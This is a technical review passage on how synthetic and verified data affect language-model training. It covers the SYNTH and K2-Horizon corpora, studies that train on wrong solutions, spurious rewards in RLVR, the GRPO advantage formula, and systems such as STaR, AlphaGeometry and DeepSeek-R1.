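Web pages rarely resemble the tests researchers give models. Maini and colleagues classified only 3.67% of RedPajama as conversational, a category that includes question-and-answer forums and customer support pages. Increasing that share to 50%, without adding synthetic text, raised benchmark accuracy from 43.2% to 44.1%. Conversational format alone therefore helps, but less than rewriting did.

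Studies disagree about question-and-answer text partly because they measure different things. A model can become better at answering questions without becoming better at predicting ordinary prose, such as a news article. Kang and colleagues measured loss on ordinary prose, which penalises a model trained only on questions and answers. Maini and colleagues used benchmarks, most of which consist of questions, and found that adding question-and-answer rewrites improved accuracy at every model size.

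The largest reported advantage for synthetic text comes from a corpus made almost entirely of tasks and answers. The PleIAs team built SYNTH, with almost 80 billion tokens, from 58,698 Wikipedia articles in several steps:

1. The team had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write examples of questions, reasoning and answers.
2. It trained smaller models to imitate those examples.
3. One of these models turned each Wikipedia passage into many different questions. Random settings controlled the difficulty, the language, the style and the kind of person asking.
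4. Another model received the question, the passage and a closely related passage, and wrote out its reasoning and an answer.

The pipeline used every passage about 100 times. It also produced other exercises, such as arithmetic, editing and multiple-choice questions. The answering model was given the passage, so its answers had a source, but the paper describes no filter to reject answers that contradicted the passage. The arithmetic answers are more reliable because the pipeline reworked the solution whenever it changed the numbers in a problem.

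To test SYNTH, the team trained three 600-million-parameter models that differed only in their pretraining text. One was trained on SYNTH, one on English Wikipedia (about 9 billion tokens, repeated roughly 17 times), and one on a collection of educational PDFs. *It's All Training* describes the latter two datasets as filtered web data, but neither was a general web crawl.

| Pretraining text | 22 multiple-choice tests | 8 open-ended tests |
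|---|---|---|
| SYNTH | 42.2% | 24.3% |
| English Wikipedia | 26.1% | 10.2% |
| Educational PDFs | 25.1% | 13.5% |

The SYNTH model leads by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice questions, but the other two models scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. They produced no valid answers at first, so the team trained them on about 100,000 conversations and 40,000 exam questions to teach them the format. The SYNTH model did not need this training. The other models' scores still don't show how much they had learned, because a model that has learned the material but can't apply it to multiple-choice questions would also score about 25%.

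The PleIAs team argues that format can't explain the whole gap, since the other models trailed even after the extra training. The open-ended tests, which had no option letters to choose from, give this some support, because SYNTH led by 11 to 14 points. But the SYNTH model had practised answering questions throughout pretraining, while the others had only a brief course at the end. A comparison with a large filtered crawl, followed by thorough post-training, would be more informative.

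When the team removed the written-out reasoning from SYNTH and retrained the model, multiple-choice accuracy fell only slightly, from 42.2% to 41.8%. Open-ended accuracy fell more, from 24.3% to 22.0%.

The SYNTH model also did well against Qwen3-0.6B, an open model of similar size, given that it trained on 158 billion tokens and Qwen3-0.6B on about 36 trillion. The SYNTH model trailed by 4.7 points on multiple-choice tests and 0.7 points on open-ended ones. The two models differ in many other ways, so this isn't a controlled test of the data. The SYNTH model fell well behind on benchmarks that test broad knowledge of the web, as expected, since its facts come from fewer than 60,000 articles.

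Synthetic text had almost no advantage over web text in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). The model, Steerling-8B, had already trained on 1.2 trillion tokens that included web pages and question-and-answer rewrites of them. From that point, the team did three separate mid-training runs of 10 billion tokens each. Half of each run was the same mathematical text, and the other half was real web text, question-and-answer rewrites, or a mixture of the two. The paper reports no check that the rewrites were correct. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 44.0% with real text, 44.1% with synthetic text and 43.9% with the mixture.

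Steerling-8B had already learned the question-and-answer format, which may be why more of it brought no benefit. The test was also not very sensitive. About three quarters of the average improvement came from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems, where the shared mathematical text probably produced most of the gain. Madsen and colleagues chose real text for the final run because it gave slightly better results on GSM8K and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

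### Larger models and longer training

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the ones people use, and the best text for a small model may not be the best for a large one. When Kang and colleagues extended their curves to larger models while holding the data at 50 billion tokens, models trained only on rewrites fell behind models trained only on the crawl. The benefit of making textbooks a third of the data also seemed to shrink.

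Before its main training run, *K2-Horizon* compared three mixes of web text and largely unverified synthetic data. The web-heavy mix had 36.8% web text and 4.1% instruction data, which consists largely of requests and model-written replies. The instruction-heavy mix had 23.0% web text and 13.1% instruction data, and the third mix favoured mathematics. For each mix, *K2-Horizon* trained 33 models with between 36 million and 1.5 billion parameters and used them to predict the loss of much larger models on several kinds of text. It then converted those losses into predicted scores on 13 benchmarks, using formulas based on separate runs.

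If the predictions are right, the ranking of the mixes in small models is a misleading guide to their ranking in large ones. In longer runs at 1.5 billion parameters, the instruction-heavy mix averaged 40.5 and the web-heavy mix 36.6, the worst of the three. The predicted order was reversed at 31.2 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, with 57.4 for the web-heavy mix, 56.7 for the mathematical one and 55.1 for the instruction-heavy one, so the team based its production data on the web-heavy mix. It did not train a 32-billion-parameter model on each mix, so the reversal at that size remains a prediction. That prediction also extrapolates very far, to models about 20 times larger than any in the fit and to about 340 times as many tokens.

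Model size may not be the main cause of the reversal. The web-heavy mix already leads by 2.2 points in the prediction for a model with 3.6 billion parameters, and its lead is still only 2.3 points at 31.2 billion. If larger models benefited more from web text, the lead should widen. The predictions also assume far more training than the small models received, which may matter more than size. The K2-Horizon team suggests that mathematical and instruction data help quickly but soon add little, while broad web text continues to help.

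All three mixes contained large amounts of synthetic data, so the experiment did not compare human text with synthetic text. Even the web category included rewrites and generated questions. The team drew part of that category from public Nemotron-CC collections, and about three quarters of the tokens it kept from them were synthetic. The result is better evidence for using broad, varied text than for using human-written text.

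BeyondWeb's results also suggest that variety helps. With longer training, the benefit of rewriting text only as plain questions and answers levelled off, while the benefit of BeyondWeb's many formats kept growing. BeyondWeb's lead over RedPajama held across model sizes, at 6.7 points for 1 billion parameters, 7.3 for 3 billion and 7.1 for 8 billion.

Variety is hard to maintain when one model writes billions of documents. The K2-Horizon team found that 73% of the programming exercises from its generator ended with "Good luck!" and had to remove the phrase. To detect less obvious repetition, the team measured how much a file compressor could shrink the text, since repetitive text compresses more. An early version of one pipeline produced text much more repetitive than web pages. After the team gave the generator retrieved documents and randomly varied instructions, its output was almost as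 varied as natural text by this measure.

### What the generator passes on

Synthetic text may also beat web text because it contains information from the generator's training data that the new model's web data lacks. Comparing it with a fixed quantity of web text can therefore be misleading, since the new model benefits indirectly from everything the generator trained on.

The generator's knowledge seems to matter little for rewriting above a modest level. Kang and colleagues repeated their rewrites with three sizes of Llama 3, an open model. The 8-billion-parameter version produced better training text than the 3-billion one. The 70-billion version was no better for questions and answers, and its Wikipedia-style rewrites were consistently worse. Maini and colleagues found similar limits, with rewrites by models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters leading to scores of 47.3%, 48.8% and 49.2%.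 When they compared four model families, the generator with the lowest benchmark scores produced the best training text, although all four results were within one point of each other.

These findings make sense if the source page supplies the facts and the generator only has to present them well. But the generators may also have passed on knowledge of their own, since even the small ones had trained on far more text than the models trained on their output. Maini and colleagues acknowledge this problem in another experiment. They had an 8-billion-parameter model write continuations of web passages, then trained a new model on 10 billion tokens of real text and 10 billion of continuations. The new model scored 46.2%, the same as a model trained on 20 billion tokens of real text. The continuations may have worked as well as real text because the generator added facts from its own training.

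Inherited knowledge probably matters more when the generator has to solve problems. The mathematical solutions in K2-Horizon's corpus come from models with 32 and 120 billion parameters that had already learned to reason at length. Ordinary web pages contain few such solutions. A small model trained on the solutions picks up skills that another developer paid to create, so its improvement doesn't show that models can improve themselves without help.

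Comparisons at equal training length also leave out the computing needed to write the synthetic text. In the SYNTH experiment, each of the three pretraining runs took between 843 and 1,015 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one specialised chip running for an hour), while producing the final corpus took about 6,100 GPU-hours. The PleIAs team divides those hours among the four models it trained on SYNTH. By that method, the 600-million-parameter model took 2,379 GPU-hours in total, compared with about 945 for the Wikipedia model and 1,019 for the PDF model. The 2,379 figure excludes the computing used to run Gemini, but each further model trained on the corpus lowers each model's share.

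## Does checking the data for correctness improve it?

To isolate the effect of a check, researchers need two training runs on the same generator's output, one with the rejected items and one without them. Even then, the filter changes more than the error rate. It leaves fewer examples unless developers generate replacements, and it changes which problems the examples cover. If a generator is reliable on easy sums but nearly always gets the balloon problem wrong, the filtered set would contain many easy sums and very few examples of the balloon problem.

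### The argument for leaving errors in

The K2-Horizon team left most of its synthetic pretraining text unchecked because it reasoned that a wrong solution still contains thousands of sound tokens. The team treats each token as a label for the text before it, so it considers the few bad tokens ordinary label noise, the occasional mislabelled examples found in most large datasets. The other tokens still show valid steps, notation and techniques. Strict checking would also reduce variety, which the team considers the main constraint when models write trillions of tokens.

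The team did remove defects that corrupt many tokens at once, such as solutions that stop partway, stray control markers and endless loops. It also verified one subset that was easy to check. Programs tested whether each response met stated requirements, such as a word limit or a banned keyword, and the team kept only responses that met all of them. This subset has 44 billion tokens, less than 1% of the synthetic text. The programs checked only the form of the responses, not whether they were true.

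In later training, the team mostly used recordings of models carrying out tasks with tools. It checked the recordings for correctness only occasionally and trained on all of them, because it thinks even failed attempts teach useful habits, such as planning and recovering from errors. In the final phase, it trained again on the correct recordings.

These are arguments for the design, and the team's account of its pretraining data doesn't test them by comparing models trained with and without the check. Its experiments on the data mix varied only the proportions of each kind of text. The reasoning assumes that most of a wrong solution is sound and that an error doesn't spoil what follows it. Other researchers have tested both assumptions.

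### Filters that did not help small models

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build data that teaches models to reason. In the main filtering test, the open reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote 63,200 answers to mathematics questions. For each filter, the team sampled 31,600 of the answers that remained and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them, so the training sets were all the same size. The team ran other comparisons on an earlier dataset of 114,000 examples and on programming answers.

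| Training data | Check | Trained model | Checked | Unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics answers | A GPT model's verdict | 7B | 40.0% | 41.6% |
| Earlier mixed dataset | Answer matching and unit tests | 7B | 41.9% | 45.0% |
| Earlier mixed dataset | Answer matching and unit tests | 32B | 64.5% | 62.1% |
| Programming answers | Unit tests written by a model | 7B | 36.0% | 38.5% |

The first three rows are averages over mathematics, programming and science benchmarks, and the last is for LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Models trained on checked data scored lower in every comparison at 7 billion parameters, but higher at 32 billion. Guha and colleagues also tried filters unrelated to correctness, such as keeping the longest answers, and none clearly beat training on all the data. They left answer filtering out of their final recipe, and the resulting 7-billion-parameter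 model outperformed earlier models of its size trained on open data.

These verifiers were fairly weak. For instance, a small GPT model wrote the unit tests, and such tests are often poor. The filters may also have removed the most useful questions. When the team compared ways of choosing questions, the best methods kept the hardest ones or those that drew the longest responses. The teacher model presumably makes most of its mistakes on hard questions, so a correctness filter would tend to shift the data towards easy ones. The team didn't test this explanation.

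A verifier can also exclude useful material simply because it can't grade it. When the team dropped proof questions, which a numerical check can't assess, average accuracy fell from 41.9% to 39.4%. Most of the drop was in programming scores, though, which were very uncertain.

### Training on wrong solutions

Some researchers have trained models only on solutions that failed the check. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems. A program checked the answers and found 22,222 right and 25,778 wrong. The team trained several Qwen and Llama models on one set or the other. On mathematics benchmarks, models trained on wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy, and 94.7% of the improvement, of models trained on right ones. On science, programming and general reasoning,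 the two groups usually scored within about a point of each other.

When Yu and colleagues tested a 4-billion-parameter model on the same problems it had trained on, its accuracy had risen by 21.5 points after training on wrong solutions and by 23.3 after training on right ones. The model had therefore not simply memorised the wrong answers. The team concludes that this kind of training mainly teaches a model to organise what it already knows into long, step-by-step reasoning. Models also improved after training on problems they could already solve, which supports this conclusion.

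The fewer right solutions there were, the more it helped to add wrong ones. With 512 right solutions, adding five times as many wrong ones raised a small model's average from 20.4% to 26.4%. This also made the training set six times larger, so the result shows that adding wrong solutions is better than adding nothing, but not that it is as good as adding more right ones.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) had already found, in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, that wrong samples did little damage and that the structure of the reasoning was critical. In an *OpenThoughts* experiment, removing the passages where the model reconsiders its work cut the average solution from about 11,600 tokens to 300, and accuracy from 51.4% to 26.3%. None of the correctness filters had nearly as large an effect.

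But correctness mattered much more on one task in *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025). The team used a 27-billion-parameter model from Google's open Gemma family to write right and wrong solutions, then trained smaller models on each set. The table gives results for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. In Countdown, the solver has to combine three or four given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target.

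| Training solutions | MATH-500 (competition problems) | GSM8K (grade-school problems) | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 17% | 29% | not available |
| Written by a model, wrong answer | 19% | 40% | 16% |
| Written by a model, right answer | 23% | 38% | 36% |

Models trained on wrong model-written solutions scored higher on both mathematics benchmarks than models trained on correct human ones. Chandra and colleagues suggest that model-written text is easier to learn from because its wording is closer to what the trained model would produce itself. Training on human solutions that the large model had paraphrased, without changing their content, raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 17% to 20%. Comparisons between synthetic and human text can therefore favour the synthetic text even when it is less correct. The figures are somewhat inflated, because they are the best test scores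 each model reached at any point in training.

Training on correct solutions roughly doubled accuracy on the game Countdown for all three models tested. The models could barely play the game before this training, and a solution requires an exact sequence of operations.

One reason for the small effects elsewhere is that a solution's final answer is a poor guide to its reasoning. Chandra and colleagues read ten Gemma solutions with right final answers and ten with wrong ones. Four of the right-answer solutions were fundamentally flawed, and six of the wrong-answer solutions had only minor mistakes. To get a cleaner contrast, the team asked the large model for solutions with invented formulas and false lemmas throughout, and mixed them with right-answer solutions. After training, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 23% with no deliberately flawed solutions to 18% with a quarter, 14% with half, 12%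 with three quarters and 8% with nothing else. The model had scored 12% before this training, so the fully flawed set made it worse. This supports the first assumption in K2-Horizon's argument, since a model can still learn from solutions whose main fault is a wrong final answer, and it shows that training can lower accuracy when the assumption fails.

### Rewards that ignore correctness

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the check determines which attempts training strengthens. In 2025, Shao and colleagues replaced it with "spurious" rewards, which were random, depended only on format or favoured wrong answers. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, random rewards, which involve no checking, raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, nearly three quarters of the 29.1-point gain from correct rewards.

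The result did not hold for other model families in the original work. Llama and OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, improved little or got worse. Even for Qwen, most of the gain disappeared on problems from AIME 2025, a competition more recent than the model. The review describes three competing explanations:

- **Contamination.** The model may have seen the test problems in pretraining. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, while Llama 3.1 8B could complete 3.8%. On a benchmark without leaked problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
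- **Amplified habits.** RLVR usually limits, or clips, how far one update can change the model. With random rewards, this may strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, which for this Qwen model includes reasoning in the style of program code.
- **Model strength.** Another group calculates that the effect of clipping is too small to act as a signal, and reports gains from random rewards in stronger models outside the Qwen family.

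*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) develops the first explanation, arguing that spurious rewards lead Qwen to retrieve memorised answers instead of reasoning. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) adds that Qwen's mathematical models are very sensitive to prompt wording. Omitting the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box can change the baseline score substantially, so the size of a reported gain depends partly on how the researchers measured the baseline.

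The debate remains open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. But none of the explanations requires the model to learn mathematics from random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that random rewards carry no information about correctness, and tests them on copies of a model saved at different points in training. The earliest copies barely improved with any reward, even a correct one. Later copies improved with correct rewards but not much with random ones. Only copies from mid-training sometimes reached high accuracy with random rewards. This suggests that a random reward can bring out skills the model has nearly mastered, while a correct reward also works earlier in training.

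The spurious-reward results are therefore weak evidence that checking is useless, but they undermine some of the evidence that it helps. A large gain on an old benchmark after training Qwen with RLVR doesn't show that the verifier was responsible unless the study also tested random rewards.

### Checking the steps as well as the answer

If a right answer often hides bad reasoning, a stricter check might do more. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, tests a method called Verified Self-Improvement. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote eight solutions to each of the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K. The filter then kept a solution only if it passed four checks:

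1. The final answer matched the reference.
2. At least 80% of the arithmetic was right when a computer-algebra program, sympy, recalculated it.
3. No quantity changed sharply between distant steps without explanation.
4. The numbers made sense, so that a count of people, for instance, was not negative or fractional.

The filter is meant to catch solutions such as one that states 9 × 5 = 50 but still gives the correct answer, 45. It rejected 34% of the solutions with right answers. The model's starting accuracy was 80.5%. Zhang trained it on the accepted solutions, had it write new ones and repeated the process for five rounds.

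| Solutions kept | Number in round 1 | Accuracy after round 1 | Accuracy after round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per problem, at random | 7,473 | 82.1% | 73.2% |
| Those with the model's most common answer | 47,561 | 84.0% | 85.1% |
| Those with the right answer | 46,836 | 84.8% | 85.8% |
| Those that passed all four checks | 30,983 | 84.2% | 91.0% |

After one round, checking the steps made no detectable difference compared with checking the answer alone, since the 0.6-point gap is smaller than the variation between repeated tests of the same model. After five rounds, the model scored 5.2 points higher with step checking, despite starting with a third fewer solutions. It also scored 5.0 points higher on MATH-500, which it had not trained on. This is the clearest evidence here that stricter verification improves training data.

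The reference answers added little. Keeping the model's most common answer, which requires no reference answers, came within a point of checking against them on GSM8K and did better on MATH-500. On problems that a model usually gets right, its most common answer is nearly as good as the reference answer.

The comparison with unchecked data is less fair. The unchecked set had about a sixth as many solutions, so errors may not be the only cause of the fall to 73.2%. The model also had to finish each training solution within 1,536 tokens, which is short for a model that reasons at length. An answer check removes solutions cut off by this limit, while random selection keeps them, so part of the benefit may come from removing unfinished text. The K2-Horizon team also filters out such broken documents. The experiment covers only one small model and grade-school arithmetic, and the step check is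 lenient. A solution with five calculations can pass with one of them wrong, and a solution whose arithmetic the program can't read passes that check automatically.

A verifier can also explain what went wrong. Wu and Raghunathan (2026) observe in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* that a model finds errors in a solution more easily when it can see a correct one. Their verifier is a copy of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and doesn't use computer algebra. They trained it to give the same feedback that the model gives when shown the correct solution, but without seeing that solution.

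They then took a generator that RLVR could no longer improve and trained it to revise its solutions using this feedback. The reward still came from checking the final answer. On hard competition problems, the generator's first-attempt accuracy, without feedback, rose from 36.7% to 47.7%. On problems that the original model had never solved in 32 attempts, it rose from 10.7% to 14.7%. The same amount of additional ordinary RLVR did not improve accuracy.

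Most of this improvement, however, evidently came from practice at revising rather than from the trained verifier. Over both groups of problems, first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 31.2% after the extra training. It still reached 29.8% when the generator criticised its own work instead of relying on a trained verifier. The trained verifier helped more when it was also available during the test. After 20 rounds of revision, accuracy was 43.3% with the verifier and 39.4% with self-criticism.

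Verified corrections don't always help. In a small pilot from *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026), a teacher that could see the correct solution rewrote faulty reasoning from the error onward. The researchers kept only the corrections that passed a check. Training on them did not reliably improve two Qwen models and sometimes lowered their accuracy. But the models already solved 86–92% of the 20 to 25 test questions, which left little room for improvement.

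### Which errors do harm

These results might fit together if errors are tolerable when scattered and early in training, but harmful when systematic or late. The evidence for the first half of that idea is fairly good. Havrilla and Iyer (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, trained models on step-by-step solutions to tasks that a program can solve exactly. They added errors to some solutions after the program had finished, so the errors didn't carry into later steps. They added errors to others during the calculation, so later steps built on them. The models coped with many errors of the first kind but struggled with smaller amounts of the second.

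In K2-Horizon's example of 2 + 2 = 5, only one token is wrong if the solution then uses 4, but if it uses 5, every later result may be wrong too, even though each step follows from the one before. A check on the final answer is more likely to catch an error that carries forward, because one that later steps don't use often leaves that answer correct.

Researchers have done less to test systematic errors, where many solutions repeat the same mistake. In Feng and colleagues' theory, these errors reverse what a model learns once they outnumber the right answers. The wrong solutions in the experiments above probably varied from one to the next, because they came from a model's ordinary mistakes or from deliberate nonsense. None of these experiments filled a dataset with one plausible misreading, such as always adding the balloons that Jake bought.

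The evidence about timing is much weaker, and some of it points the other way. Yu and colleagues' wrong solutions did almost no harm even though they came late, in post-training. Noise early in training can also be harmful. In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) replaced some pretraining sequences with random tokens, and the models ended with a higher loss on clean text. They also cite earlier work in which noise cut the amount of knowledge a model could store by up to a factor of 20. Random tokens are quite different from false statements, so this doesn't settle how much factual errors matter in pretraining. The K2-Horizon team's decision to save correct examples for last is consistent with the timing idea but doesn't test it. A proper test would give matched models the same errors at different stages,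 which none of these studies did.

A model's prior knowledge seems to explain more than timing does. Wrong solutions and random rewards worked best on school and competition mathematics, with models that had seen a lot of it in pretraining. Correctness mattered much more for Countdown, which the models could barely play, and for the eigenvalue task of Feng and colleagues, where each new model was trained from scratch. A wrong example can draw out an existing skill nearly as well as a right one, but a model learning a new skill has no other correct examples to learn from if the training data is wrong. One result in *OpenThoughts* doesn't fit this account, because only the 32-billion-parameter model benefited from checking, though it presumably knew more mathematics than the 7-billion-parameter one.

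## How does a model learn from answers that a program can check?

Developers use the results of a program's checks to train a model in two main ways. In rejection sampling, they keep the solutions that pass and train the model to imitate them. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), they score the model's attempts and adjust the model after every batch to make successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. Both methods need a model that already succeeds some of the time, and most language models reach that point by first training on human writing.

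### Keeping the solutions that pass

An influential early example of rejection sampling is the Self-Taught Reasoner, or STaR. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, started with GPT-J, an open pretrained model with 6 billion parameters. They also had a set of problems with known answers and about ten examples of written-out reasoning. Each round had four steps:

1. The model wrote reasoning and an answer for every problem, with the worked examples in its prompt.
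2. A program compared each answer with the key and discarded the solutions that got it wrong.
3. For each failed problem, the team gave the model the right answer as a hint and had it write reasoning that led there. If it succeeded, they kept the new solution but removed the hint.
4. They fine-tuned the original GPT-J on everything they had kept, and used the resulting model for the next round.

Without the third step, a problem that the model never solves adds nothing to the training data. If GPT-J always answered the balloon problem with 9, it would never train on a solution ending in 6. Giving the model the correct answer as a hint solves this, but it can also lead the model to write reasoning that merely justifies that answer.

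On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, GPT-J scored 36.6% with worked examples in its prompt and 60.0% after training on the answers without reasoning. With STaR, it scored 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, STaR raised its score from 3.1% to 10.7%, and hints made little difference. The method did not work with GPT-2, an older and weaker model, even on addition.

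STaR drew one solution per problem in each round. Later versions usually draw several, as Zhang's five-round experiment did. However, when Zelikman and colleagues sampled more widely by making GPT-J's output more random, the model more often reached right answers through wrong reasoning, and training on those solutions produced worse models.

Rejection sampling remains part of larger training programmes, including the final phase of K2-Horizon's.

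### Scoring attempts against one another

A widely used method for RLVR is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model writes a group of G attempts at the same problem, and the verifier gives each attempt a reward *r*, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The training procedure then computes an advantage for each attempt:

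A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G),

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and attempts with a negative one become less likely.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the balloon problem and two of them give the correct answer, 6. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each passing attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each failing attempt has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The two positive values and the six negative ones add up to zero.

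More generally, if a share *p* of the attempts pass, the advantage is √((1 − *p*)/*p*) for a pass and −√(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for a failure. A rare success or a rare failure therefore has a strong effect on training.

| Passing attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
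| 8 | 0 | – |

When all the attempts get the same reward, the standard deviation is zero and the formula would divide by zero. Developers usually add a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes every advantage zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

The next step is to change the model. Let ρ be the probability that the updated model gives to an attempt, divided by the probability it had when the model wrote it. Training tries to increase the average of

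min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A),

where clip keeps ρ between the two limits. If ε is 0.2, there is no further benefit from making a passing attempt more likely once its probability has risen by 20%, or from making a failing one less likely once its probability has fallen by 20%. This is the clipping at issue in the debate over random rewards. DeepSeek's version also includes a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model.

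Every step in an attempt gets the same advantage, so flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer becomes more likely, and sound steps before a slip in the last line become less likely. Over many problems, good steps should appear in passing attempts more often than bad ones, so these errors partly cancel out.

An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict the reward. GRPO doesn't need this network because it uses the group's average reward as the prediction.

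Researchers were still using the same formula in November 2026, for example in *Structure Over Scale* (2026). They also continue to work on problems where all of the model's attempts fail. *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (2026) proposes recovering a training signal from these problems with a small add-on that operates while the model writes its attempts.

### Training data that changes with the model

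A fixed corpus stays the same as the model improves. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) points out that in RLVR, the model being trained generates the data as training progresses. If the model starts making a new mistake, that mistake soon appears in its attempts, where the verifier can catch it. Once it reliably solves the balloon problem, all eight attempts pass and the problem stops affecting training. Rejection sampling falls in between, because it generates new data each round but keeps that data fixed until the next.

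With RLVR, a model can also learn from failed attempts. In the balloon example, rejection sampling would discard the six failing attempts, whereas GRPO uses them to make the answer 9 less likely. But these failures show only that 9 is wrong, while the passing attempts show that 6 is right, so the probability taken from 9 could go to another wrong answer.

### Starting without human text

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, is a well-known example of a system that learned without human examples. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it started with the rules of a game and a network with random settings. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each move and a prediction of the final result. Before each move in training, a search procedure used the network to explore 800 possible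 continuations and produce better move probabilities.

AlphaZero chose moves for both sides of each game with a search guided by its neural network, and the rules determined who had won. Training then brought the network's move probabilities closer to those from the search, and its predictions of each game's result closer to the actual result. A better network made the search stronger, which gave the network better moves to learn from.

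AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. The full run lasted nine hours, during which 5,000 specialised chips generated 44 million games. The trained program then played 100 games against Stockfish and lost none.

Chess suits this approach because even random players sometimes win, so a network can learn from its first games. A network that wrote random characters would almost never produce a proof that a verifier accepts. Chess also has a fixed starting position, whereas a system that learns mathematics needs a supply of different problems. AlphaZero's team trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that one trained for chess can't play Go well.

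A program wrote correct proofs for AlphaGeometry to learn from, so the model could start learning before it had produced a correct proof itself. In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) generated nearly a billion random sets of geometric premises, such as a triangle with certain points and lines. A symbolic engine, a program that applies fixed rules of geometry and algebra, deduced everything it could from each set. For each conclusion, the program then traced which premises and steps it depended on. Removing duplicates left about 100 million theorems with proofs.

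Some proofs needed a point that did not appear in the theorem, such as the midpoint of a side. Finding such points is the hard part of many geometry problems, because the possibilities are endless and the engine can't add points on its own. The team trained a language model from scratch on all the proofs, then trained it further on the 9% that needed extra points, using no web text. To solve a new problem, the engine deduces what it can. If it gets stuck, the model suggests a point and the engine tries again.

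Trinh and colleagues tested several sources of extra points on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students.

| Source of extra points | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| None (symbolic engine alone) | 14 |
| GPT-4, a general model from OpenAI | 15 |
| Rules written by people | 18 |
| Model trained on the generated proofs | 25 |

All four cases used the same engine, so the 11 additional problems are good evidence that training on the generated proofs produced a real ability. GPT-4 had trained on far more text, but it had to learn the engine's notation from only instructions and a few examples, whereas that notation appeared millions of times in the other model's training data. GPT-4 is also an old model now, so its result is weak evidence about current general models.

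The engine's rules allowed only valid deductions, so the experiment had no faulty proofs for comparison and could not measure the value of checking. The experiment also depended on people having already written a nearly complete set of rules for the subject. Even so, after excluding combinatorial problems, the team could translate only about 75% of the relevant olympiad geometry problems into its notation.

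### Starting from a pretrained model

DeepSeek created DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying RLVR to a general language model without first training it to imitate worked solutions. The "Zero" refers to that missing step. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the base model had 671 billion parameters and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. DeepSeek added no synthetic data on purpose, but some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. The text also included a lot of mathematics and code.

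DeepSeek then trained the model on questions with checkable answers. A program compared mathematical answers with a reference and ran code against tests. The model received a further reward for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it could not check them reliably.

Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. Average accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's solutions also became much longer, and it more often rechecked its work or tried a different approach, although DeepSeek had not given it examples of this.

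Starting accuracy matters because the model learns from a group of attempts only if at least one succeeds. On a problem that the model solves 15.6% of the time, a group of 16 attempts has about a 93% chance of including a right answer. If the model solved the problem only once in a thousand attempts, that chance would be 1.6%, and the model would learn nothing from nearly every group. DeepSeek credits pretraining for the model's ability to produce plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could then identify and strengthen. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR can take a model beyond what its base model could already do.

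R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek built a second model, R1, using both methods described above. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples, applied RLVR, used rejection sampling to collect more solutions for fine-tuning, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. For open-ended requests, that last round used other models' judgements of helpfulness and safety. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, only slightly above R1-Zero. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's replies to those of a reference model, R1 scored 87.6%, compared with 24.7% for R1-Zero. The extra stages mainly improved how the model followed instructions and presented its answers.

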